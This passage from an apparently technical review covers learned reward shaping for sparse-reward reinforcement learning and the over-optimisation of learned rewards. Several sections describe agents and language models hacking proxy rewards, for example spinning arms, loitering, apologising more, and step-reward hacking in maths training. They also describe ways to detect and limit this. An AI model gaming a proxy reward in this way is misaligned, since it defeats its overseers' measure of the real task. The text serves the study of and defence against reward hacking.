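r_total(s, a) = r(s, a) + r̂(s, a) + B(s)

As before, r is the original reward, r̂ is the learned reward and B is the bonus. In the experiments, B(s) = 1/√(1 + n), where n is the number of earlier visits to the state. The bonus is 1 for a new state, 0.5 after three visits and 0.1 after 99, so it draws the agent towards unfamiliar states. Training raises r̂ for actions that did better than average under the original reward, rather than using rankings, but it too has no signal before the first success.

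Devidze proved how much each part contributes in a simple case. The agent starts on a chain of states with n₁ states to its right, the last of which is the goal, and n₂ to its left. The proof is for a simplified learning algorithm and moves that never fail.

| Added to the original reward | Steps needed to learn an optimal policy | With n₁ = 20 and n₂ = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | At least 2^(n₁ − 1) on average | At least 524,288 |
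| Learned reward | At least 2^(n₁ − 1) on average | At least 524,288 |
| Exploration bonus | n₁(n₁ + n₂ + 2) | 1,240 |
| Both | At most n₁ + n₂ + 2 | At most 62 |

The learned reward doesn't help on its own because the agent still has to reach the goal by chance. Once the bonus has led the agent there, the learned reward makes the rest of the learning much faster.

The experiments used a chain of the same size, a grid with four rooms, and a line on which the agent had to pick the right key out of ten before going to the goal. Moves sometimes failed at random. Each environment had a second version with a distracting reward of 0.01. On the line, agents received this reward for reaching the goal without the right key. ExploRS outperformed SORS, LIRPG, its bonus alone and its learned reward alone in all six versions, averaged over 20 or 30 runs. On the line with the distracting reward, SORS,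 LIRPG and ExploRS without its bonus all did worse than the original reward alone.

These results support the criticism, but the environments are small enough that counting visits is easy. Devidze also added the SORS reward to the original reward and used an adapted version of LIRPG. None of the tests gave SORS the same exploration bonus. They therefore show that a learned reward needs help with exploration, but not that a ranked reward would benefit less from that help.

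### Learning from steps without reward

Once the agent has found a few rewards, the steps that earned nothing can also be useful. *Shaping Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Huang and Sun, 2025) uses them in its method, SSRS. The method borrows from semi-supervised learning, where a model trains on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Steps with a non-zero reward serve as the labelled examples.

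SSRS keeps a list of the distinct reward values the agent has received. For each step, two networks estimate how well each value fits, one from the state and action and the other from the next state, and SSRS averages the two estimates. If the average for a value exceeds a threshold, the step gets that value as its reward; otherwise it gets 0. The step before opening the door might therefore get a reward of 1 because it resembles the step that opens it.

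The networks train on the zero-reward steps by comparing two distorted versions of each state, one with slight noise and the other with stronger changes, such as smoothing or blanking out part of it. When the networks are confident about both versions, the loss penalises them for giving different answers. This encourages them to treat similar steps alike, but it doesn't measure whether their answers are right. SSRS also doesn't take back the extra reward if the agent fails, so an agent could learn to loiter near the door.

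Li and colleagues compared SSRS with SORS on only one task, FetchReach, in which a robot arm moves its hand to a target. SSRS did better over three runs. This is weak evidence about sparse rewards, which are usually zero at most steps, because FetchReach gives the agent −1 at every step until it reaches the target and 0 once it is there. The graph also shows each run's best score so far, so it wouldn't show whether a policy later got worse.

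SSRS's headline result is a best score on Montezuma's Revenge nearly twice that of a different method, reward-conditioned policies. In a separate test on the same game, its best score averaged 167 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 104. Like SORS, SSRS can't start learning a useful reward function until the agent has found a reward in the environment.

### Features that merely accompany success

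Even with plenty of varied trajectories, a network may reward the wrong thing. Tien, He and colleagues tested this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) on three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They used the true reward to label the comparisons, as SORS does with the original reward. To get good and bad trajectories, they replaced varying shares of a trained policy's actions with random ones.

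They trained each reward network on 52,326 pairs and tested it on 1,770 pairs from trajectories it had not seen. New agents then trained for a million steps on either the learned reward or the true one, with three runs each:

| Task | Test pairs ranked correctly | Success with the true reward | Success with the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 82.7% | 10.0% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 99.0% | 60.3% |
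| Scratching | 92.8% | 97.0% | 1.3% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the failing policies a higher return than the successful ones, so the failures were not due to poor training of the policies.

In the feeding task, nearly all the training trajectories brought the spoon to the mouth from the front, so the network could rank them either by the distance from the spoon to the mouth or by a signed distance that becomes negative behind the mouth. It learned the signed distance, so the robot got more reward for moving the spoon behind the person's head than for feeding them. In the reaching task, fast joint movement was slightly more common in states with high reward, and the agent learned to fold its arm and spin.

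When Tien and colleagues removed irrelevant inputs such as joint angles and speeds, performance on the reaching task improved almost in proportion to the number removed. Removing irrelevant inputs did not help on the feeding task, because the misleading input there was the spoon's position, which the network needs. Leaving out relevant inputs can also hurt performance. In a separate comparison on the feeding task, agents succeeded 97.3% of the time when the reward network received all the relevant inputs, but only 4.0% when it received no information about the food. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing the food. A reward network trained on rankings may therefore need more inputs than the policy does, especially if the original reward depends on something the agent can't observe.

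Ranking accuracy was a poor indicator of these problems. With noisy labels, some networks that ranked 99.5% of validation pairs correctly led to worse policies than networks trained on less data that ranked 98.5% correctly.

This setup was a harder test than SORS in one respect, because the reward networks never learned from the new agents' behaviour. In SORS, the store would gain trajectories of the spinning arm, with low original returns. If the agent also produced better trajectories, comparing the two would lower the learned reward for spinning. This correction is inferred from the design of the SORS loop.

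In a newer test, *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) uses six small grid tasks with deliberately misleading features. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stops. When an agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, the water becomes calm, so the network may reward calm water instead of reaching the goal. In another task, the agent has to fetch a key. Most keys are yellow in training, but keys in the test can be any colour.

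They compared standard training on ranked pairs with IMPEC, which sorts trajectories into a complete order and chooses the next one to rank by how much it should reduce uncertainty about the reward. The average returns over five runs included these:

| Task | Standard training | IMPEC |
|---|---|---|
| Water glass, empty grid | 12.90 | 18.13 |
| Water glass, grid with lava | 8.70 | 17.65 |
| Key of varying colour | 10.60 | 11.52 |
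| Door in varying positions | 1.58 | 1.67 |

The averages mostly reflect how many of the five runs learned to rely on the wrong feature. On the lava task, standard training had a standard deviation of 12.83, compared with 1.97 for IMPEC. The researchers describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong, and no method did well on the door task. SORS could already sort all its trajectories by the returns the environment provides, but it could use IMPEC's method of choosing which ones to compare.

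### Summed reward or regret

A learned reward would directly identify the important steps if it gave each action its optimal advantage, which is how much worse the action is than the best one available. In the key-and-door task, an agent facing the key would get less reward for turning away than for stepping towards it, even before it reached the door.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, show how an ordinary ranking loss can produce such a reward. Suppose a judge prefers the segment with less regret, where regret is

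regret = Σ [V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)]

and V* and Q* are the values under an optimal policy. Each term is the optimal advantage with its sign reversed, so the judge in effect prefers the segment whose advantages have the higher sum. The Bradley–Terry loss fits a function whose sum over a segment explains the choices. If the choices reflect regret, that function approximates the optimal advantage, even though the designer calls it a reward.

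Using the exact optimal advantage as the reward keeps the optimal policies optimal. The best action in every state gets 0 and every other action gets less, so the agent only has to look one step ahead. Potential-based shaping with the optimal value function as the potential gives the same reward.

Whether this applies to labels from the environment depends on what the program compares. In a deterministic environment without discounting, the terms telescope:

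regret = V*(first state) − [rewards in the segment + V*(last state)]

If two complete episodes start in the same state, the first term is the same for both and the value after the end is 0, so the episode with the higher return has the lower regret. The optimal advantage therefore fits the environment's labels perfectly, but so does the original sparse reward. As with the key reward and the door reward, the labels can't be used to choose between them.

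For shorter segments, return and regret can rank segments differently. Knox and colleagues give an example in which every step has a reward of −1. Two segments of two steps each have a return of −2, but the one in which the agent heads for the goal has a regret of 0, and the one in which it heads away has a regret of 4 because the agent also has to walk back. In the key-and-door task, a segment in which the agent picks up the key and one in which it stands in a corner both have a return of 0, because a segment's return leaves out what the segment makes possible later.

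Adding the last state's value and subtracting the first state's would correct the labels, but this requires the optimal value function. An estimate might be enough, though Saxena and colleagues got poor rankings when they scored trajectories with a successful policy's value function. Giving each segment the rank of its whole episode, as T-REX does, accounts for later consequences but also credits the segment for everything that happened before it.

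Knox and colleagues tested the idea with simulated judges that compared segments by regret. Q-learning agents in 100 environments learned faster with the fitted advantage as a dense reward than with the true reward. The main danger was again the undetermined zero point, which could make the agent loop forever or end an episode too early. Including segments that continued past the end of an episode, with a reward of 0 for each extra step, brought the zero point closer to its correct value.

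In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, training on a synthetic judge's labels sometimes led to better policies than training on the true reward. Regret does not explain this, because the judge compared clips by their summed reward. The improvement must have come from how the network generalised or from some other feature of training.

### Weighting the steps within a comparison

Some recent methods try to find the decisive steps inside the compared trajectories. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, first examined rewards learned from rankings in the ordinary way. In a task where a robot closes a box, the learned rewards were almost constant within a segment, while the true rewards varied. In a peg-pulling task, over 40% of the true rewards were below 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but most of the learned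 ones were around 0.4 to 0.5.

The logistic loss keeps separating two segments after the better one has the higher total, though more weakly, and does not stop there as they argue. A more likely cause is that its gradient is the same for the predicted reward of every step in a segment.

Their method, SPW, changes this by using one expert demonstration. For each step in a segment, the program finds the most similar state and action in the demonstration and measures the distance dₜ to it. The weight of the step is

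wₜ = exp(−dₜ/τ) / Σ exp(−dᵢ/τ)

where the sum runs over all steps i in the segment and τ controls how evenly the program spreads the weights. With τ = 0.7, the best setting in the experiments, three steps at distances of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.2 get weights of 0.56, 0.32 and 0.12. The Bradley–Terry loss then compares weighted sums of the rewards, so the first step gets almost five times as strong a push as the third.

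Gao and colleagues tested SPW on eight simulated robot-arm tasks with 100 or 200 labelled pairs and five runs per task. The policies all trained on fixed data with the same algorithm. With 200 pairs, the success rates in percent were:

| Task | Ordinary ranked reward | Preference Transformer | LiRE | SPW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling out a peg | 28.4 | 32.4 | 39.6 | 63.2 |
| Closing a box | 2.0 | 0.8 | 25.6 | 41.2 |
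| Sweeping | 23.2 | 0.0 | 28.4 | 74.8 |
| Sweeping into a hole | 24.8 | 54.4 | 56.0 | 64.4 |
| Pulling a handle | 27.4 | 24.8 | 65.4 | 59.0 |
| Turning a dial | 44.0 | 43.2 | 50.4 | 48.4 |
| Opening a drawer | 94.8 | 83.2 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| Pulling a lever | 95.2 | 72.8 | 93.2 | 98.4 |
| Average | 42.5 | 39.0 | 56.1 | 68.7 |

LiRE, the method from *Listwise Reward Estimation*, learns from ranked lists and did better than SPW on two tasks without using a demonstration. Preference Transformer uses a larger network that learns from the comparisons how much weight to give each step. On average, it did slightly worse than the ordinary ranked reward. This suggests that a few hundred labels are not enough to locate the decisive steps without other information.

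The demonstration alone doesn't explain SPW's advantage. Directly imitating it led to low success rates on most tasks, and so did using it to pretrain the policy before learning from rankings. Gao and colleagues also tried adding a second loss that divided each segment's total reward among its steps according to the same weights, but success on the sweeping task was 36.8%, compared with 74.8% for SPW.

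However, a step can resemble the expert's without being important. If an arm crosses empty space just as the expert did, those steps get high weights even if every failed attempt did the same. The weighting also creates a mismatch between the ranking loss, which compares weighted sums of rewards, and the policy's objective, which is the ordinary discounted sum. Suppose one segment has rewards of 1 and 0 with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and another has two rewards of 0.6 with weights that also sum to 1. The first has the higher weighted sum, 0.9 against 0.6, but the lower ordinary sum, 1 against 1.2. A perfect fit to the ranking therefore no longer guarantees that the learned reward has the right optimal policy, even in a deterministic environment.

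SORS has no expert, but it could use the agent's own best episode as the demonstration. None of these experiments tested this, and the agent would still have to succeed once before the weights could be informative.

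## Over-optimisation of the learned reward

A learned reward that correctly ranks the current policy's trajectories may rank later ones incorrectly as the policy changes. The learned return then usually keeps rising while the original return stalls or falls, which researchers call over-optimisation or reward hacking. The risk is greatest for methods such as SORS and IMAP, which train the policy on the learned reward alone.

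### How training finds the errors

The reward network learns from trajectories that the agent has already produced, so its rewards for unfamiliar behaviour can be too high or too low. Policy training favours behaviour with the highest learned reward, so the agent moves away from behaviour whose reward is too low and spends more and more of its time on behaviour whose reward is too high.

A low average error does little to prevent over-optimisation. Suppose the program has stored a million steps, and the learned reward is exact on all of them except 100 steps in one corner of the room, where it is 1 too high. The average error is only 0.0001 because the early policies rarely went to that corner, but a policy that spends 200 steps there gains 200 in learned return without doing anything useful.

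*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites a related result by Zhu and colleagues. A policy trained on the reward that best fits a set of comparisons can fail, while one trained on a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the reward succeeds if the comparisons cover the relevant behaviour.

In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model accidentally learned to give high scores to responses that contained apologies. A language model trained with this reward can raise its score by apologising more, even if its answers don't improve.

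### An error that segment comparisons cannot reveal

A learned reward can rank every training pair correctly and still be dangerous to optimise. Suppose the network in the key-and-door task outputs the original reward plus 0.1 at every step. If the program compares only 20-step segments, the extra 0.1 changes no ranking, and testing the network on new 20-step segments would not reveal it.

Whole episodes differ in length, however, and the agent controls when they end:

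| Episode | Steps | Reward for the door | Total from the constant | Learned return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent opens the door | 20 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Agent wanders until time runs out | 200 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

An agent that maximises the learned return will therefore wander. Discounting with γ = 0.99 narrows the gap, but wandering still earns about 8.7, compared with about 2.6 for opening the door. Without discounting, opening the door earns more than wandering only if the constant is below 1/180 (about 0.0056).

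The same constant would be harmless if the network added it once to the score of a whole output. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that, when the best of several language model answers is selected by score, adding a constant to every score does not change which one is chosen, however many answers there are.

Random errors can also add up over an episode. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that summing imperfect step rewards amplifies their errors and lets a model exploit steps with spuriously high rewards. PURE, a method for training language models to reason, therefore values a step by the lowest reward that follows instead of by the sum. In the example, wandering would then be worth 0.1 however long it lasted. But the successful episode would also be worth 0.1, because its lowest step reward is the same, so the agent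 would still need the outcome reward, which PURE can include, to prefer the door. The minimum would suit a ranked reward less well, because the Bradley–Terry loss trains the network so that the sums of its rewards match the ranking.

### Errors in the learned reward and loopholes in the original

Sometimes the original reward itself encourages unwanted behaviour, as it did in Coast Runners. A learned reward that matches the original ranking will then encourage the same behaviour, and training it more accurately will not help. The original return can help to distinguish this problem from an error in the learned reward. It stalls or falls when the learned reward is wrong, but is high when the agent exploits a loophole in the original reward and leaves the task undone.

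The oscillating ARMS agents mostly fit the second description. Abboud and Gal gave each agent a reward of 0.01 for every move onto a waypoint, so an agent that stepped back and forth could collect it on every other step, for a total of 1.28 over a 256-step episode. An agent that walked along its route without being blocked would collect up to 2.56. Because walking can bring more reward than oscillating even with this flaw, the loophole does not fully explain why the agents got stuck.

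Abboud and Gal attribute the rest to a feedback loop between the policy and the reward network:

1. Early in training, the agents often collide or block each other, so their trajectories cover only a narrow range of situations.
2. The reward network trains on these similar trajectories and learns little about the value of other behaviour.
3. The policy adapts to the resulting reward and produces more trajectories of the same kind.

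All agents shared one policy network, which probably made them more likely to learn the same behaviour. The program also replaced half of its stored trajectory segments before each round of reward training, so older behaviour soon disappeared from the comparisons.

To break the loop, Abboud and Gal raised the exploration coefficient, which controls how strongly training encourages varied actions, from 0.023 to 0.35. They then measured throughput, the number of goals that all the agents together reached per time step:

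| Algorithm | Agents | Throughput with low exploration | Throughput with high exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 8 | 0.002 | 0.034 |
| IPPO | 16 | 0.002 | 0.031 |
| IPPO | 32 | 0.010 | 0.118 |
| MAPPO | 8 | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| MAPPO | 16 | 0.006 | 0.044 |
| MAPPO | 32 | 0.005 | 0.116 |

With 32 agents, a throughput of 0.118 means about 30 goals per episode, or roughly one per agent. With low exploration, the same number of agents reached two or three goals in total. The relative improvement is large, but the agents still performed poorly. With 8 agents, MAPPO barely improved, and the IPPO result varied between evaluation runs by more than its average. Each figure comes from a single trained policy, the one with the median reward in its group.

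More exploration could lower the final original reward even as the agents reached more goals. Anyone monitoring only the original return would have preferred the oscillating agents. Changing the original reward would address the loophole directly, for example by rewarding goals instead of waypoints or by penalising an agent for each step back along its route.

### How far the two rewards drift apart

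Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the best-known early measurements of over-optimisation, using language models that write answers to prompts. They used a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, so they could measure the true score at any point. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. The answer with the higher gold score was always labelled as better, just as SORS always ranks the trajectory with the higher original return above the other.

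They then optimised against the proxies in two ways. Reinforcement learning changed the policy itself, while best-of-n sampling generated n answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases, the gold score first rose and then fell as the proxy score continued to climb. The gain in gold score followed these formulas:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

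Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the original. The constant α describes the initial improvement and β how quickly over-optimisation sets in. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, best-of-n works best at d = 2, where it raises the gold score by 1. This corresponds to choosing among about 148 answers. With 60,000 answers, d is about 3.2 and the gain shrinks to 0.66. Gao and colleagues fitted their best-of-n formula to samples of up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed its prediction for up to 60,000.

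Proxies with more parameters or more training data led to higher gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, though, did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the optimisation but did not over-optimise any sooner.

Their analysis also helps to explain why the gold score falls. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing answers with higher proxy scores would still raise the average gold score, but more slowly. If the gold score and the noise had equal variance, each extra point of proxy score would add half a point of gold score on average. The fall must therefore have another cause, such as errors that favour particular kinds of answer.

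These experiments used a frozen reward model that scored each answer as a whole. They do not show how quickly SORS would over-optimise, because its reward network keeps learning and its step rewards add up over an episode.

#### More comparisons help slowly

Aouad and colleagues asked how much further a policy can safely move when the reward model has more training data. They proved that the gain in true reward is at most

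σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true rewards and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1 and no tight limit on K, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9σ, and a million allow 5.4σ. A thousandfold increase in data thus raises the ceiling by only 38%. The best value of K also grows with the logarithm of M, so ten times as many comparisons justify adding only about 2.3 to it.

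The ceiling applies whether the labels are exact or follow the Bradley–Terry model. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, a curve of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance.

SORS can get around this limit. The proof assumes that the pairs are chosen without any knowledge of the rewards, and that knowing the true reward of one answer doesn't help the learner predict the reward of any other. But SORS compares trajectories from a policy that has already improved, and its network generalises between similar states. The result is still a reason not to collect one large batch of comparisons at the start and rely on it throughout training.

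#### Agents that act over many steps

*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) measured over-optimisation in a setting closer to SORS. A 3-billion-parameter language model played ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. It had up to 30 actions per task, and the environment rewarded only the outcome. A second model learned from 10,000 recorded attempts to predict, after each action, how well the attempt would turn out, and the first model trained on these predictions.

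After 400 training steps, the success rate began to fall, from 82% to 70%, while the learned reward kept rising on validation tasks. The reward model was trained by regression, but a version trained on ranked pairs of actions with the Bradley–Terry loss performed about as well, at least with 70,000 attempts, so there is little reason to expect that ranking alone would have prevented the decline.

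*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trained language models to solve mathematics problems by rewarding each step of their reasoning. In some runs, the models hacked the reward so quickly that the researchers could not evaluate those runs. They scored others at the last checkpoint before the hacking began. They also tried adding a reward for verified answers on 10% of the data. The developers of PURE had recommended this precaution because they considered hacking inevitable with step rewards alone.

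The true reward often rises and then falls during optimisation, but not always. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites work by Khalaf and colleagues on methods that choose among a model's outputs, where the true reward can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall first and recover later. The pattern depends on whether optimisation favours the behaviour that the proxy gets wrong.

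### Updating the reward on fresh trajectories

SORS can correct errors in the learned reward because it keeps adding trajectories from the latest policy to its comparisons. The agents that learned to spin an arm or play endless volleys in Tien's and Christiano's experiments trained on rewards that were never corrected this way.

In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared frozen and updated reward models directly. Their method, PRIME, trains a language model on mathematics and programming problems. Its reward model is trained only on whether each complete answer is right, then computes a reward for each token from a ratio of probabilities, much as iStar does for each step. To test the reward model during training, they paired right and wrong answers from the current policy and checked how often the right one received the higher total reward.

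The frozen model's accuracy started high but gradually declined as the policy changed, while the accuracy of the updated models rose. When both versions started from the same specially trained reward model, the policy trained with the updated version also performed better. This is good evidence for updating, because accuracy was measured on the current policy's own answers, where over-optimisation would cause harm.

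A reward model that started as a copy of the policy's own starting model worked better than one already trained on 500,000 additional examples written by other language models, even though the copy initially gave every token a reward of zero. Cui and colleagues suggest that the copy had a smaller mismatch to overcome because it learned only from the policy's own answers. For an agent like SORS, this is a reason not to train the reward network extensively on other agents' trajectories before the agent starts.

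The policy in these experiments also received the outcome reward, which probably limited the damage from the frozen model. The gap might have been wider if the policy had trained on the learned reward alone, as in SORS.

The timing of updates seems to matter less. In one variant, Cui and colleagues updated the reward model and then recomputed the rewards for the same batch of answers. This made the rewards more accurate but left the policy's performance about the same. A reward model that lags one batch behind the policy may therefore be good enough. SORS reuses much older experience, so it would benefit more from recomputing its stored rewards.

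Choudhury updated the reward model in larger steps. After each round of policy training, the latest policy made 10,000 new attempts, and the reward model trained on the results before the next round began. Success rose from 64.9% at the start to 73.9%, 85.8% and then 88.1%. It levelled off in each round, and retraining the reward model allowed further progress. The last gain was small, and Choudhury suspects that the model had reached the limits of its capacity. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern with human feedback, where repeated retraining slows over-optimisation but brings smaller gains each time.

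Liu and colleagues also train iStar's reward model on the current policy's attempts, to keep the step rewards suited to that policy's behaviour. However, a batch that contains only failures gives the reward model no pairs to learn from.

Updating the learned reward frequently can destabilise training, because the policy's value estimates may never settle if the reward changes too quickly. Bahrpeyma lists the relationship between the speed of adaptation and the stability of the learner as an unresolved problem. No experiment described here identifies a safe update rate for ranked rewards.

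### Ensembles, bounded rewards and limits on policy change

An ensemble of reward models might reveal when the policy has reached situations unlike those in the training data, because models trained differently should disagree there. Choudhury tested this by training several reward models on different parts of the data. The scores of all the models kept rising while the success rate fell, so the ensemble did not reveal the problem. All the models had learned from attempts by the same policy, so their training data probably had the same gaps.

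Averaging four networks, as SORS does, reduces errors that differ between networks but not errors they share. A more cautious method could use the lowest output instead. If four networks give a step rewards of 1.0, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the average is 0.4 and the lowest is 0.1, so the agent gains much less from one network's error. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which pessimistic adjustments or more robust ensembles reduced over-optimisation. Ensembles can therefore help to limit over-optimisation, even though Choudhury's ensemble did not detect it.

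Bounding the learned reward limits the error at each step but not the total error over an episode. In ARMS, no learned reward can exceed 0.1, but an agent could collect 25.6 in 256 steps by finding a place where the network always gives the maximum. The constant reward of 0.1 that led the agent to wander in the key-and-door example is also within this bound, and the ARMS agents oscillated despite it.

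Another option is to keep the policy close to a reference policy by subtracting a penalty that grows with the KL divergence between them. Gao and colleagues found that this worked much like stopping early. The policy stayed closer to the reference policy, but at any given distance from it, the gold score was no better than without the penalty. They warn that this result could depend on their settings. *GRPO-Guard* (2025), which deals with image-generation models, adds that a heavy penalty can slow real improvement.

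An agent that starts from random behaviour would not learn the task if it had to stay close to its starting policy. Choudhury instead limits how far each new policy moves from the previous one, whose attempts trained the current reward model. The policy can then change a lot over many small updates, with new data at each one. Gao and colleagues found that PPO's built-in limit on the change from one policy to the next seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty for moving away from the starting policy, though they could not explain why.

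Soft actor-critic's bonus for varied behaviour also provides some protection. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Summa and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier proofs that maximising reward plus such a bonus is equivalent to optimising for the worst-case reward within a certain distance of the training reward. A KL penalty has a similar interpretation, with a distance that depends on the reference policy. The paper's own method ignores reward differences that amount to potential-based shaping, and it outperformed other robust methods in the reported experiments. However, the guarantee covers only rewards within the chosen distance. A reward learned from rankings can be far from the true reward in states the agent has never visited, and no one knows in advance how large the distance needs to be.

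### Checking against the original return

Over-optimisation is easier to check for when a program learns from the environment's own reward than when it learns from human comparisons. In SORS, every training episode comes with its original return, so the program can check for over-optimisation without extra data. When people supply the comparisons, each check on a new policy takes more of their time.

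One test is to rank the newest trajectories by both the learned reward and the environment reward before the reward network trains on them. If the network orders 90% of old pairs correctly but only 60% of new ones, the policy is probably producing trajectories on which the learned reward is unreliable. The test should also compare new trajectories with old ones, because an error that inflates all the new returns equally would leave their order unchanged but could rank them all above older trajectories that did better.

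The original returns can also correct the error if the program compares whole episodes. In the key-and-door example, the learned reward gives 20 to the failed, wandering episode and 3 to the successful one. The Bradley–Terry model then assigns the correct order a probability of about 4 in 100 million, so training on this comparison lowers the learned reward for every step of the wandering episode almost as strongly as the loss allows. Comparing 20-step segments would not have the same effect, however many comparisons the program made.

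The usual signs of healthy training are a poor substitute for this check. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) trained an agent with PPO on a correct reward, then introduced a constant bias into the learning signal. The true return declined, but the policy kept updating and training showed no sign of collapse. Disturbing the agent's advantage estimates had a similar effect.

The program can also use the original return to decide when to stop training or which earlier version of the policy to restore. However, chance affects each measurement. Suppose 20 versions of a policy all succeed half the time, and the program tests each on 20 episodes. The highest-scoring one will typically appear to succeed about 71% of the time. Testing it again on new episodes gives a fairer estimate. Stopping at the first decline in return may also end training before the policy has reached its potential, as *GRPO-Guard* points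 out.

Rare successes make the check much less informative. If an agent succeeds in 1% of episodes, there is a 37% chance that 100 episodes contain no success, so the program would need far more than 100 episodes to detect a decline. Before the first success, the original return stays at zero, and a rising learned return could mean either that the agent is getting closer to the door or that it has found an error in the learned reward.

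An agent that repeats a single behaviour causes a similar problem, because its new trajectories have nearly the same original return and provide few useful comparisons. If the program has kept some earlier successes, it can still rank them above the new failures and so lower the learned reward for the repeated behaviour. Otherwise, the agent has to explore more to produce trajectories with clearly different returns.

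The original return may also be too coarse to reveal particular kinds of failure. *CriticHack* (2026) studies robots trained on rewards that a model computes from images, and describes cases in which the overall success rate rises while one kind of failure becomes more common. In a drawer task, an automatic success detector marked a larger share of attempts on the wrong object as successful than of real successes. A program that used such a detector as its original reward would rank attempts on the wrong object too high, and its check for over-optimisation would rely on the same faulty labels.
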